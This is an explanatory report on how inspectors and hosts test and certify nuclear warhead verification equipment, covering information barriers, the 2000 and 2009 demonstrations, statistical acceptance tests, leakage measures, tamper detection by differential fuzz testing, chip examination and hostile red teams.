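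They have to choose between these plans before testing starts. If the builder can wait until the first error to decide that one is allowed, the 95% no longer holds. They also have to settle the number of attempts in advance. A detector with an error rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test by luck. If its builder can submit it ten times unchanged, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

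The parties need fewer trials when a verdict comes from an underlying measurement. The Mayak specification, for example, sets a margin of three standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely repeated readings scatter. If the readings follow the usual bell curve, an item with that margin will fail by chance about once in 740 measurements. Confirming such a rate by counting errors would take some 2,200 trials without a mistake, whereas a few dozen readings give a fair estimate of the scatter. This method assumes that rare, extreme readings also follow the curve, which a few dozen measurements can't check. Analysts also need to see the readings, so they would have to use unclassified samples.

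All these figures depend on the trials resembling real use. Three hundred measurements of one test sphere are good evidence of how the equipment performs on that sphere, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform on a warhead with a different shape in a different container. If the object is secret, the inspector may be unable to judge how different it is from the sphere.

### Random trials and deliberate cheating

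Even perfectly representative trials measure only the rate of errors that arise by chance. A miss rate of 1% means that the detector missed one in a hundred of the fakes the testers tried. A cheating host looks for an arrangement of material that turns the lamp green, instead of picking a fake at random. If it finds one, it uses that arrangement every time, and the miss rate in real use is 100% even though the test result was accurate.

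Tampering with the detector has the same effect. The box with the hidden ten-press switch would pass all 299 trials. The one-in-a-million chance of the sequence appearing in a random trial is unrelated to its chance of appearing in an inspection, because the host can use the switch whenever it wants.

With the Open Skies cameras, it is the inspector who might cheat. Some aircraft carry filters that deliberately blur the image so that they can fly lower. For a panoramic camera shared by ten countries, Dunay and colleagues list a minimum height of 786 metres with such a filter, and 3,810 metres or more in its other configurations. If resolution changes in proportion to height, as the formula assumes, a crew that secretly removed the filter and flew at 786 metres would get a resolution of about 6 centimetres, five times sharper than the treaty allows. Fifty more passes over the target during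 the approval week would not prevent this.

The treaty instead deals with the risk by letting the host inspect the aircraft before the flight, ask for a demonstration flight over a target and put its own monitors on board. The host can use these measures to check that the camera is still in the same condition as when it passed.

Random selection can help catch a cheating host if the inspector makes the selection after the host has committed itself. Suppose the host has put scrap in five of 100 sealed containers, and the inspector then picks 20 at random to measure. The inspector has about a 68% chance of picking at least one fake, because the host could not know which containers would be chosen. But the inspector will recognise a fake only if the detector gives a true reading when measuring it.

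## The host's tests for leaks

Before a detector measures any of those sealed containers, the host has to be confident that the inspector will learn only the colour of the lamp. Watching the lamp can't establish this, because secrets may leave the equipment by other routes. Whiteson and MacArthur distinguish three. Secret data may travel along the connection that carries the agreed result. They may cross the barrier with something else that has to get through, such as electric power or a technician's tools. The equipment may also radiate them as radio waves, light or sound. Whiteson and MacArthur rank having no crossing at all as the safest remedy. They rank rules about what people may do last, because people make mistakes, especially over many years.

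### From the detector to the lamp

In August 2000, at the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration, American laboratories showed Russian officials equipment with a typical information barrier. *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Dransfield and colleagues, 2000) describes its parts. Radiation detectors measure the container and send their signals by cable into a shielded metal cabinet. Inside, small computers called analyzers turn the signals into quantities such as the isotope ratio, which are still secret. Another computer compares these quantities with stored thresholds. Its yes-or-no answers then pass to a panel of red and green lights through the data barrier, a circuit whose only function is to block everything else and which is simple enough for both parties to check.

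The design also limits how much secret information exists at each stage. White notes that each analyzer processes only the data for its own measurements, and that a mechanical iris on each gamma-ray detector keeps the count rate the same for strong and weak sources. A constant count rate should prevent the leak Tolk described, in which the length of a measurement reveals the source's strength.

A separate device, the security watchdog, monitors the doors and supplies power to all the other parts. If somebody opens a door, a relay cuts the power at once, which erases the measurement data. About 20 seconds later a second relay can restore the power with the door still open, but only if the equipment holds a specially modified container reserved for unclassified material. This container presses only one of two push-buttons, whereas an ordinary container presses both and an empty chamber presses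 neither. In "open mode", with the door open and the power restored, the inspector can see the complete measurement of a test source, but in "secure mode", with the doors closed, only the lights work.

The watchdog consists of relays, with no chips or software. Its only connection to the computers is the power line, so they receive no signal showing whether a door is open or whether the item is secret. MacArthur and colleagues say this separation gives the inspector some assurance that the computers treat a warhead the same way as a test source.

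### The American demonstration of 2000

Three US national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest, built the system for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. It determined six attributes in about an hour: the presence of plutonium, the time since its last purification, its isotope ratio, its mass, its symmetry and the absence of oxide.

*The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* describes how Russian officials at Los Alamos watched the system measure the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon on August 16, 2000. The operators first measured two unclassified samples in open mode, a lopsided stack of plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They then closed the doors and measured the weapon core. Afterwards, the visitors chose the oxide to be measured again, this time in secure mode, to see whether the lights would match those from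 open mode. The operators also provoked a shutdown by trying to breach the barrier. At the end, the Russians could look at the equipment up close and question the experts.

That gave the Russian side two known samples, one comparison between the modes and a view of the hardware, but no chance to take parts away to examine in private. According to White, the United States certified the system for use at its own facility and documented it as if Russia would authenticate it. The laboratories never intended this copy for service, but built it to convince the Russian delegation that such equipment could protect secrets and that an inspector could authenticate it. The technology still needed work, and in June 2001 Los Alamos issued the Mayak specification for a successor with four attributes.

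### The Trilateral Initiative and the Russian-built AVNG

Under the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked from 1996 to 2002 on a way for the Agency to inspect plutonium from dismantled weapons while its form was still secret. American experts demonstrated a prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. It measured three attributes: the presence of plutonium, its isotope ratio and its mass. The prototype ran partly on a desktop computer with Windows and the Agency's standard neutron software. White reports that the United States never certified it for use on secret items and that nobody authenticated it.

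The next system, the AVNG, came from Russia. Smith and MacArthur (2019) record in *AVNG* that all three parties took part in the initial design and that the United States then paid for the Russian nuclear laboratory VNIIEF to build the system in the closed city of Sarov. It relied more on software than the American systems did, and its shielding was essentially a room instead of a set of boxes.

The system used two computers to keep the modes separate. According to *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010), the control computer received sensor readings showing whether the doors were shut and what kind of container was inside. Grooves in the side of a container marked its contents as unclassified. The measurement computer had no access to these sensors. It could send data to the control computer but not receive any from it, so it ran the same calculations for every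 item.

VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG over three days in June 2009, and *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) lists the measurements. The mass threshold was 2 kilograms and the ratio threshold 0.1. A 3.5-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.07 produced three green lights. A 1-kilogram source with the same ratio should fail on mass, and a 1-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.25 should fail on both. The operators also measured an "imitator" that contained no plutonium, only californium to produce neutrons and europium to produce gamma rays. Every item gave the correct pattern of lights. Russia had also made a source of exactly 2 kilograms with a ratio of 0.10, which sits on both thresholds and would have been the hardest case, but the paper lists no measurement of it at the demonstration.

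On the third day the operators measured the source with a ratio of 0.25 in open mode. They then filled in the groove on its container so the system would treat the source as secret, removed the external monitor and measured it again with only the lights.

The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, followed events by telephone and watched each morning's video in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to smile and wave at the camera. Each day they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the video. At one point they chose which source came next. They knew the design well from years of joint meetings, and American experts had checked the data from earlier measurements of the plutonium sources.

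These precautions are good evidence that the film showed the AVNG measuring the declared sources on the declared day. They provide much less evidence about the electronics, and none of them would have detected a hidden switch. Thron and colleagues accept that authenticating such a system generally can't produce absolute confidence, only many layers of partial confidence.

By the time the AVNG worked, the inspection programme behind it, the Trilateral Initiative, had been over for almost seven years. Thomas Shea, who led the Agency's side of the initiative, recalls that elections changed the leadership in both states and that the new administrations decided to end the effort and call it a success. The two states had also disagreed about what to submit. The United States wanted to present whole weapon cores, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. *Results and Lessons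 from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, reports that Shea counted the authentication of instruments among the unresolved issues. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, adds that staff turnover delayed the AVNG and that its engineers depended on budgets and policymakers. The 2009 demonstration completed a contract between laboratories, but there was no inspection agreement under which the AVNG could be used.

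### The tests, step by step

White reports that Russia certified the AVNG for its facility, just as the United States had certified its own system. The host's approval was therefore not the obstacle in either case. The two countries' tests, together with those described in other American papers, suggest a procedure.

*Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) defines certification broadly enough to include everything the host needs before it lets the system operate in its facility. The host's safety officers therefore start by checking the equipment, including the radioactive sources that calibrate it, against the site's ordinary rules on health, environment, safety and security. Luke points out that the host must follow these rules even though they have nothing to do with the agreement, so he assumes that the host will provide the equipment even when both sides have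 designed it.

The host then checks for emissions. Tolk lists radio waves, high-frequency signals on cables and sound. The host can measure two very different unclassified sources and compare what the instruments pick up outside the shielding. If the emissions change with the source, they carry information about it. However, Hirsch, MacArthur and Whiteson (2001), in *A Vulnerability Assessment of a General Attribute Measurement System*, warn that a transmitter may stay silent until an inspector, or a signal from outside the building, triggers it. A survey detects only equipment that is transmitting at the time, so the host also has to examine the parts, search the visitors and check the inspector's seals in case they can act as a trigger.

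Visitors may also carry in detectors without meaning to. *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of the film badge that people wear near radioactive material to record their dose. A badge worn beside a warhead for an hour measures the warhead's radiation, with no information barrier to protect the result.

To check for data left in memory, the host measures a test source, cuts the power and looks for any trace of the result. In case the memory faded too slowly, the American designers let operators press an emergency button, release it and let the computers restart, which overwrites the memory. Operators could repeat this as often as necessary before anyone opened the door. Calibration needs special care because, as Hirsch and colleagues note, it is the only time the system writes to memory while taking data,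 and calibration values may have to survive an interruption. The host must therefore make sure that nobody can run a calibration with a secret item inside. In a related test, operators told the AVNG to calibrate with an empty container, and the calibration failed, as it should.

If the inspector supplied the chips, the host's test for leftover memory can miss memory in places the host doesn't know to check. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) states that nobody can yet fully inspect the hardware of modern digital chips, whose features are smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre.

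Next the host causes faults on purpose. At Sarov the operators opened the door of the electronics room during a secret measurement, opened the detector during a non-secret one, pressed the emergency stop and switched off the main circuit breaker. The computers shut down in a controlled way each time. The American designers went through their watchdog component by component. Its relays need current to keep the system on, so a broken wire turns the system off, and each cabinet door has two switches, either of which can cut the power. The host should also check how the system reports a fault because, as MacArthur and colleagues explain in their 1998 paper, an error signal also crosses the barrier.

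Hirsch and colleagues want frequent tests of the mechanism that selects open or secure mode, because an error could display a warhead's complete data on a screen. Both systems identified an unclassified item by its container. Neither the grooves nor the push-buttons could show whether somebody had put the wrong material into a modified container, so the host has to guard those containers as carefully as the equipment.

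### What repeated answers reveal

A device can pass all the tests described so far and still reveal a secret through its lamp. Suppose an item's true isotope ratio is 0.064, the host wants to keep it secret, and the inspector may change the threshold between measurements. The lamp turns green if the ratio is below the threshold. The inspector starts with a threshold of 0.1 and then always picks the middle of the range in which the ratio could still lie.

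| Threshold | Lamp | What the inspector now knows about the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Green | Below 0.1 |
| 0.05 | Red | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| 0.075 | Green | Between 0.05 and 0.075 |
| 0.0625 | Red | Between 0.0625 and 0.075 |
| 0.06875 | Green | Between 0.0625 and 0.06875 |
| 0.065625 | Green | Between 0.0625 and 0.065625 |

Each answer after the first halves the range. Six answers determine the ratio to within about 0.003, and eleven would determine it to within 0.0001 with a perfect instrument. Real readings vary, so the lamp is unreliable when the threshold is very close to the true value, but the inspector could repeat those measurements.

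A fixed threshold, as in the Mayak specification, prevents this search, but scatter in the readings still creates a leak. Suppose the threshold is 0.07 and the readings have a standard deviation of 5% of the true value. An item with a ratio of 0.064 will then show red about 3% of the time. An inspector who measures it 100 times and counts three red lamps can infer that the ratio is roughly 0.063 to 0.065. With a threshold of 0.1, the same item would show green every time, and the inspector would learn only that the ratio is well below 0.1.

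A wide gap between genuine items and the threshold therefore protects secrets as well as preventing false alarms. With the margin of three standard deviations in the Mayak specification, the red lamp would most likely never light in 100 measurements.

The host also needs to limit the number of runs on each item, counting runs on every machine. The American system's mass threshold was 500 grams and the AVNG's was 2 kilograms, so an item that passed on the first and failed on the second would have a mass between those figures. The Trilateral Initiative planned to set the threshold separately for each facility, so testing an item again after moving it to another facility could also have revealed a range for its mass.

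The number of runs can't be too small either, because even equipment that nobody has tampered with sometimes gives a wrong answer. Whiteson and MacArthur ask for an agreed procedure for remeasuring an item after an error. If a red lamp counts only when a second measurement confirms it, the limit must allow at least two runs. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* also requires the parties to agree in advance on what to measure, for how long and with which statistical test.

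Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues explain in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* why a host usually can't demand that the lamp reveal nothing about the secret, even if it might prefer to. If X is the secret and Y is what the lamp shows, a perfect barrier would satisfy p(X | Y) = p(X), meaning that seeing the lamp wouldn't change the inspector's beliefs about X. This holds only if X and Y are statistically independent. If the isotope ratio is secret, a lamp that depends on it can't meet this condition.

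They propose measuring the leak in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In their example, a genuine item contains caesium and either cobalt or yttrium, and the host wants to hide which. A lamp shows "valid" if the gamma-ray count falls within a window. For one width of the window, the lamp could reveal nearly 0.8 bits about the hidden element, out of a possible 1. A much narrower window would reveal very little about it and still help the inspector judge whether the item was genuine.

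The size of the leak also depends on what the inspector believed beforehand, which the host doesn't know. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, divide the average amount learned into two parts:

learning = I(Θ; X) + D(p_true(X) ‖ p₀(X))

Here Θ is the secret property and X is the measurement result. The first term is the mutual information, which measures how much the result depends on the secret, and the host can calculate it alone. The second term measures how far the inspector's expectations, p₀, were from the truth. If every warhead of a certain type passes, the lamp is always green and the first term is zero. But an inspector who had expected only one in ten to pass still learns log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. The host therefore can't assume that one lamp reveals at most one bit. Repeated measurements add to the total, usually by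 less each time.

Reinhardt and colleagues deal with the unknown beliefs by assuming the worst case for the host. The host and inspector could measure much of the equipment's performance together on unclassified objects, so a maximum leak in bits could in principle become an acceptance criterion. That maximum would be hard to agree on. Macdonald and Kemp expect the owner of a warhead not to disclose how much it values each secret, because those values are sensitive too. The parties could then agree on how to run the test, but only the host would know what result it would accept, and the inspector could not tell a genuine refusal from an excuse.

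### What the barrier hides from the inspector

Whiteson and MacArthur write that protecting the data and convincing the inspector are "generally competing and mutually exclusive" goals. MacArthur and colleagues' 1998 paper describes a simple design in which the detector and computers stay secret even after the warhead has gone. Erasing the memory helps both parties. If the host is satisfied that nothing remains, it can let the inspector open the doors and repeat a test with a known source.

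But the measurement of the warhead is gone, so a red lamp could mean missing plutonium, a thick container wall or a failing detector. Opening a door shuts the machine down to protect the host's secrets, but a host that expected a red lamp could also open one deliberately to avoid a result. The parties would have to agree that an interrupted measurement counts as no result and that the item must be measured again, even though each new run may reveal a little more.

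The inspector also has to infer how the equipment treats a warhead from how it treats test sources. Keeping the mode signal away from the measurement computer strengthens this inference, but the computer still receives the detector data. A rigged program could use that data to identify the few known test sources by their mass and isotope ratio, give correct answers for those and show green for everything else.

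## The inspector's tests for false readings

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites the case because a host could rig a warhead detector in the same way.

If the inspector can't rule out false readings, the detector is a waste of money. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) points out that trusting the host's declaration about the container would be cheaper than trusting its declaration about the equipment. The inspector's five main kinds of test, from weakest to strongest, are functional tests, comparison with a trusted copy, comparison of each design stage with the one before, destructive examination, and attack by a hostile team. Kouzes and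 colleagues expect the cost to rise more and more steeply as the inspector demands more confidence, which can approach 100% but never reach it.

### Known sources and the New START detectors

A functional test with known radioactive sources can confirm the equipment's calibration, but Geelhood and colleagues note that it reveals a hidden switch only if the host supplies the trigger during the test. The trigger could be a radio signal, but it could also be the length of a button press, the pause between two presses, or the container's bar code or weight.

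The inspector can make the test harder to recognise. Kouzes and colleagues suggest feeding the electronics artificial signals, either recorded from a similar system or generated by a mathematical model. The inspector could then imitate plutonium of almost any mass and isotope ratio, and a program that could recognise only a few physical sources would soon show green when it should show red. But artificial signals bypass the detector itself, and they don't help against a switch that responds to a date or a button press.

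The New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, relied mainly on functional tests. Its inspectors used neutron detectors to check objects that the host had declared non-nuclear. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes a newer American model that inspectors had recently taken to Russia for the first time.

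The two states agreed in advance on the inspectors' methods and pass marks. To check a detector they had brought, inspectors took two readings of the background radiation and two with a small neutron source touching the detector. The two source readings had to agree to within 30% of their average, and the detector's sensitivity had to be within 15% of its laboratory value. At the inspection site, they compared the object's neutron count with a limit equal to the average background plus four times its square root, or 140 for a background of 100. But a counter with a hidden switch could have passed the check and then concealed a warhead, if the switch was turned on afterward to hold the reading near 100.

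According to Vavrek and colleagues, New START authentication included little or no testing of the counter's software for tampering. They attribute this largely to the measurement being a simple neutron count. The host did have opportunities to tamper with the equipment, which the inspector supplied. It could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling the equipment in the inspector's presence, and between inspections the equipment stayed in a building the host controlled. Vavrek and colleagues expect a treaty that measures warheads directly to need stricter authentication.

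No such treaty is in sight. New START entered into force in February 2011, and the United States and Russia extended it for five years in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) dates its expiry to February 5, 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits, but Donald Trump declined, and negotiations on a successor had not begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). At their November summit in Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

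### Comparison with a trusted copy

Once the inspector's experts examine a program and find it sound, they can keep a trusted copy, often called a golden copy, and later check that the device still holds the same program. Brotz calls this an exact comparison, because a single different bit makes the check fail. The parties can compare the whole program or only its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of data that commits its owner to the data without revealing it.

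The weak point is the machine that calculates the hash, which could be rigged to store the correct hash and display it on request. In one method that Geelhood and colleagues describe, the inspector prevents this by choosing extra data on the spot that the device must include in the calculation, so nobody can prepare the answer. The device could still keep an untouched copy of the program in spare memory and hash that copy while running an altered one, though their rule against unused memory makes this harder. They also want the inspector to authenticate any display that the host provides, since it could easily show a false result.

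An exact comparison leaves very little doubt that two files are identical, but it doesn't check anything outside them. An unchanged program can call an altered library (a collection of ready-made functions) or run on altered hardware. If the golden copy contains a hidden switch, a device with the same switch will pass the comparison.

### Differential fuzz testing

Vavrek and colleagues looked for a way to test the program, its libraries and the hardware together. They connected a small computer to a detector, a ten-centimetre cube of sodium iodide that gives off a flash of light when it absorbs a gamma ray. They tampered with numpy, a standard mathematical library the measuring program used, but left the program itself alone, so a hash of its source code would have been unchanged. While the program was running, a hidden script replaced numpy's functions for copying and saving data.

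In the first attack, the altered library duplicated a random 10% of the recorded gamma rays, but only when the computer's clock read between 2 and 3 pm, the hour of the inspection. This would let a host remove 10% of the radioactive material from a warhead, keep it, and still show the expected amount of radiation.

Before the host receives the equipment, the inspector measures a known source many times, with randomly chosen settings for each measurement, and keeps the results as a baseline. Some of the settings are deliberately abnormal. When the equipment comes back, the inspector repeats the same series and compares the results. This is called differential fuzz testing, from "fuzz", the programmers' term for random inputs. In the experiment, the researchers measured a caesium source 100 times in each series, for 30 seconds each time, or 50 minutes in all. They varied the amplification of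 the signal, the width of the electronic pulses and the clock, which they set to random times between 1 and 4 pm.

Two measurements of a radioactive source are never identical, because atoms decay at random. The researchers therefore calculated how far each pair of measurements differed:

χ²/ν = (1/J) × Σ (before − after)² ÷ (before + after)

Here "before" and "after" are the counts in one energy channel, and the sum runs over all J = 1,024 channels. If the two measurements differ only by chance, the result is about 1. A channel with 1,000 counts before and 1,100 after would add 100² ÷ 2,100, or about 4.8, to the sum.

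With the alarm threshold at 2, the untouched detector raised no alarms, while the rigged one raised 38 in 100 measurements. That is close to the one third the researchers expected, because one of the three possible hours triggered the attack.

The second attack would have made a warhead with missing material look complete. It compared the total count with an expected value, then added or deleted gamma rays to make up the difference. But the abnormal settings also changed the count, so the library altered measurements that needed no correction, and 70 of the 100 measurements raised an alarm. The threshold this time was 4, because the detector's ordinary drift had grown. The untouched detector also exceeded it once, possibly because it had just started up. The researchers counted a single alarm as a failure, so an honest host would have failed the second test. In a treaty, the parties would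 have to fix the threshold before seeing the data and decide how to treat the first measurement after the detector starts up.

A test with caesium would miss an altered library that activated only when it detected uranium or plutonium. Vavrek and colleagues accept that the inspector may need standard uranium or plutonium sources, which are harder to handle. They also expect the method to be less useful behind an information barrier, which typically releases only one to six yes-or-no answers, and on warhead detectors, which have few adjustable settings by design. The method therefore suits an open instrument better than the box with the green lamp.

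The inspector also can't add to the baseline after handing over the equipment, so if somebody later thinks of a new trigger, there is no trustworthy earlier measurement to compare with. Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, tried comparing the suspect detector with a different one that had never left the inspector's laboratory. They used three old sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers and an attack that worked only on Sundays. Ordinary differences between detectors already produced values of about 3 to 15, so a simple threshold no longer worked. Plotted against pulse width, the values from the attacked measurements were clearly higher than the rest.

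This is promising, but the test still needs a more definite pass mark than "visible on a graph". The Sunday attack also duplicated half of the gamma rays, compared with a tenth in the earlier study. By the formula, duplicating a tenth would raise the value only about a twentieth as much, which might be hard to see among the ordinary differences.

The method suits an agreement made in advance because the parties can write down the procedure, the number of measurements and the threshold, while the inspector keeps the random settings secret. The host then knows the rules of the test but can't prepare the equipment for the particular settings the inspector will use.

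### Comparing each design stage with the one before

A new design has no golden copy until somebody has established that the design does what it should and nothing else. Brotz proposes establishing this in stages. For a circuit board, engineers turn the requirements into a circuit diagram, the diagram into a list of connections, the list into a layout and the layout into a finished board. At each stage, the inspector checks that the new version has every function of the previous one and no others. Each version that passes becomes the reference for the next.

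Brotz calls this a functional comparison, because the two things compared have different forms and can't match bit for bit. It takes more judgement than an exact comparison. The inspector could skip the intermediate stages and compare the finished device directly with the requirements, but Brotz expects this to be harder and less certain. Once a functional comparison has shown that a version can be trusted, later checks can be exact. For example, after experts have compared the machine code with its source code, they can use that machine code as the golden copy before every inspection.

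The inspector can also make part of the first check exact. Geelhood and colleagues want the host to hand over the source code, the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine code) and full instructions. The inspector's team then builds the program and requires it to match the installed one exactly. This catches a host that shows one source code and installs another, but not one that supplies a rigged compiler. Such a compiler can insert a hidden function into every program it translates, including new copies of itself, while the source code still looks clean. Vavrek and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have access to the compiler as well.

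People can also overlook a fault in plain sight. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write code that looks innocent but misbehaves. The 2015 contest had an arms control theme.

Brotz suggests measuring how often a comparison method misses changes by introducing some deliberately. Testers first give the method pairs that match, such as connection lists and the correct layouts made from them. The share it identifies as matching is its sensitivity. Then they add or remove parts of the circuit, make layouts from the altered lists and compare those with the original list. The share it identifies as different is its specificity. If a method correctly identifies 48 of 50 correct layouts and 45 of 50 altered ones, its sensitivity is 96% and its specificity 90%, so its false alarm rate is 4% and its miss rate 10%.

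This gives the parties a number they could put in an agreement, instead of an assurance that experts checked the design. But the number depends on which changes the testers planted. The method in the example might have found all of 40 obvious changes and only half of ten subtle ones, and a cheating host would choose a subtle one. Brotz notes that the complexity of the design and the nature of the changes may both affect the scores. He also suggests dividing the work between two organisations, so that one tests the other's designs blind.

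Computer-checked proofs could make the software stages much stronger. Programmers state the requirements in a formal language, and a proof-checking program confirms that the code meets them for every possible input. A proof that the code can do only what the requirements allow also rules out extra functions. For the box with four buttons, one proof would cover every ten-press sequence. Vavrek and colleagues list formal methods among recent recommendations for treaty software.

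AI tools could reduce the labour by drafting such proofs or by searching code for hidden functions. It doesn't matter what wrote a proof, because each party can verify it with a checker it trusts. An AI search that finds nothing deserves less trust, because it could have missed a hidden function. The host could also run the same tool on its own code in advance and revise the code until the warnings stopped.

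Both techniques work on code and circuit descriptions. A proof about a program assumes that the processor behaves as specified, and a proof about a circuit assumes that the factory built that circuit. The techniques can greatly reduce doubt about a design, but they can't show what is inside the chip being inspected.

### Taking chips apart

Specialists can check the chip itself by polishing or etching away one layer at a time, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the design. This can show that the chip's wiring matches the design, but it destroys the chip and doesn't check any others. The parties would therefore choose at random which copies to destroy. An attacker may alter only some of the chips in a batch, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns, so even if every chip in the sample matches the design,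 the rest may not.

Engineers call a malicious change to a chip a hardware trojan. Some trojans add circuitry, which a microscope can find, but in 2013 researchers described a kind that adds none. Transistors depend on small amounts of other elements, called dopants, that the manufacturer mixes into the silicon. An attacker can fix a transistor permanently on or off by changing the dopants in a few places. The wiring still matches the design, so pictures of the metal layers don't reveal the change.

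Specialists are more likely to find such a change if they also examine the contact layer, where the wiring meets the silicon. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the cost of imaging that layer well at 16 times the cost of imaging a metal layer, so examiners can afford it for only a few chips.

Many chips contain a circuit that tests the rest of the chip, but this offers limited protection. The self-test usually condenses its results into a short signature, and a different circuit can occasionally produce the same one, so an attacker can look for a change that leaves the signature intact. The 2015 paper also points out that an attacker at the factory can alter any added detection circuit so that it never reports the trojan.

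Researchers are still studying this problem. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines how an attacker could exploit standard cells, the ready-made blocks from which engineers assemble most chips. Other researchers try to find trojans without destroying the chip. The 2022 paper used a microscope that measures magnetic fields and a neural network that sorts the measurements. Such a method could check more chips than a destructive one if it can distinguish a trojan from ordinary variation between chips.

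According to the 2022 paper, nobody can add a trojan of this kind after the factory has made and packaged the chip. A host that receives finished chips would have to replace them with altered ones, which it would need a factory's help to get. For commercial software, Kouzes and colleagues suggest a "blind buy" of a widely sold product. The same idea should help with chips unless the host controls the manufacturer, because a manufacturer that doesn't know which chips will go into a warhead detector would have to alter a great many of them.

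### Hostile teams and security theatre

All the tests so far look for particular kinds of fault. A hostile team tries any method it can think of to make the equipment show green when it should show red. Success proves that the equipment can be fooled, but failure is harder to interpret, because a state with years to prepare may find an attack that a few specialists missed in a month.

The strongest advocates of such testing are sceptical about treaty equipment in general. Roger Johnston and Jon Warner's job at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States was to attack security devices. Their paper *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* calls measures "security theatre" if they look protective but do little to stop a determined opponent. They list 25 warning signs, including great urgency to negotiate a technology's acceptance, developers who badly want it to work, and the absence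 of anyone with a hacker's mentality. By their count, work on information barriers shows or is likely to show 17 of the signs, and seals typically show 16. The rule that two people must be present for sensitive work shows only six.

They think it is possible to build an information barrier that works reliably and keeps the host's secrets. They doubt that anyone can build one that an inspector should believe if the host makes and operates it. They also think designers worry too much about software and hidden switches, which they don't consider the most likely forms of attack.

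The scores are weak evidence. They are Johnston and Warner's own judgements, and the two admit that some of the signs, such as enthusiastic developers, also fit effective measures. Their experience with seals is more troubling. They studied hundreds of designs and found that most were easy to fool and that inspectors rarely had the training to notice. The inspector needs seals to preserve the result of almost every test described here.

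They also don't think security theatre is always bad. It can get inspectors into a nuclear site, where they may learn a lot by looking around and talking to people, and it can serve as a stopgap while negotiators work on something better. The danger is that the parties start to believe it works.

Acceptance criteria written in advance could make this worse. A cheating host can learn from a published list of tests what it has to defeat, and officials may treat a completed list as proof of security. The best reply is to follow Johnston and Warner's own advice, which is to attack a design "early, often, and iteratively", while there is still time to change it, and not to let its developers decide whether to use it. Negotiators can write both into the criteria. A clause might require that a team chosen by the inspector receive two copies of the equipment and all the documents, work on them for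 60 days, and repeat the exercise after every major change.

The pass mark is harder to write. Johnston and Warner hold that any security device can be defeated, so no equipment could pass a test that required it to be unbeatable. They find it more useful to ask how difficult, expensive, slow and risky an attack is. The clause could say that the equipment fails if the team produces a false green within the 60 days, using agreed tools and without leaving signs that an inspector would notice. Planted changes would show how good the team is. If it finds 18 out of 20, its failure to find anything else is stronger evidence that there is nothing else to find than if it finds only five.

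The clause should leave the team free to choose its methods. Kouzes and colleagues consider it a deterrent if the host doesn't know everything the inspector does to authenticate the equipment. They also treat the list of feared attacks and the decision about how much testing is enough as sensitive. Disclosing everything about the tests would remove the deterrent and reveal this sensitive information. The parties can still agree on the team's time, access and tools, and on what counts as a successful attack.

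The parties also have to decide what happens when an attack succeeds. A host whose specialists found a weakness might keep quiet and use it, so the inspector needs its own team to look for false readings. But an inspector looking for an excuse could demand a new design after each discovery, so the clause should require the team to demonstrate any attack it cites in an objection. The host can then see that the objection is real, and the designers can try to fix the fault.

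## Building and handing over the equipment

A test result describes a device only as it was on the day of the test. A detector that completed 299 trials without an error in June can show green for scrap metal in July if the host spends an evening alone with it and replaces a memory chip. Likewise, the host can no longer rely on its search for transmitters once an inspector has opened the device, because the inspector could have added one.

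The inspector and the host therefore each want to be the last to examine the equipment in private. A joint final examination would settle the dispute, but each party would have to work in front of the other. The inspector would reveal which attacks it fears and how it searches for them, and the host would reveal which leaks it considers serious.

### Who supplies the equipment

Under international nuclear safeguards, the inspecting agency designs, builds and authenticates its own instruments, and the host then has a chance to certify them. MacArthur and colleagues call this an inspector-driven regime. The American demonstration system of 2000 was host-driven, meaning that the host designed, built and certified it. In such a regime, the inspector's opportunity to authenticate the equipment is "often very constrained".

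Tolk also recommends blind buys from a third party. He would purchase enough processors and memory chips at the start to last for the whole inspection regime, if possible from a single production lot to simplify inspection. But the parts would then sit in one party's storeroom for years. By Brotz's rule they would count as that party's own, and the advantage of buying from a third party would be lost.

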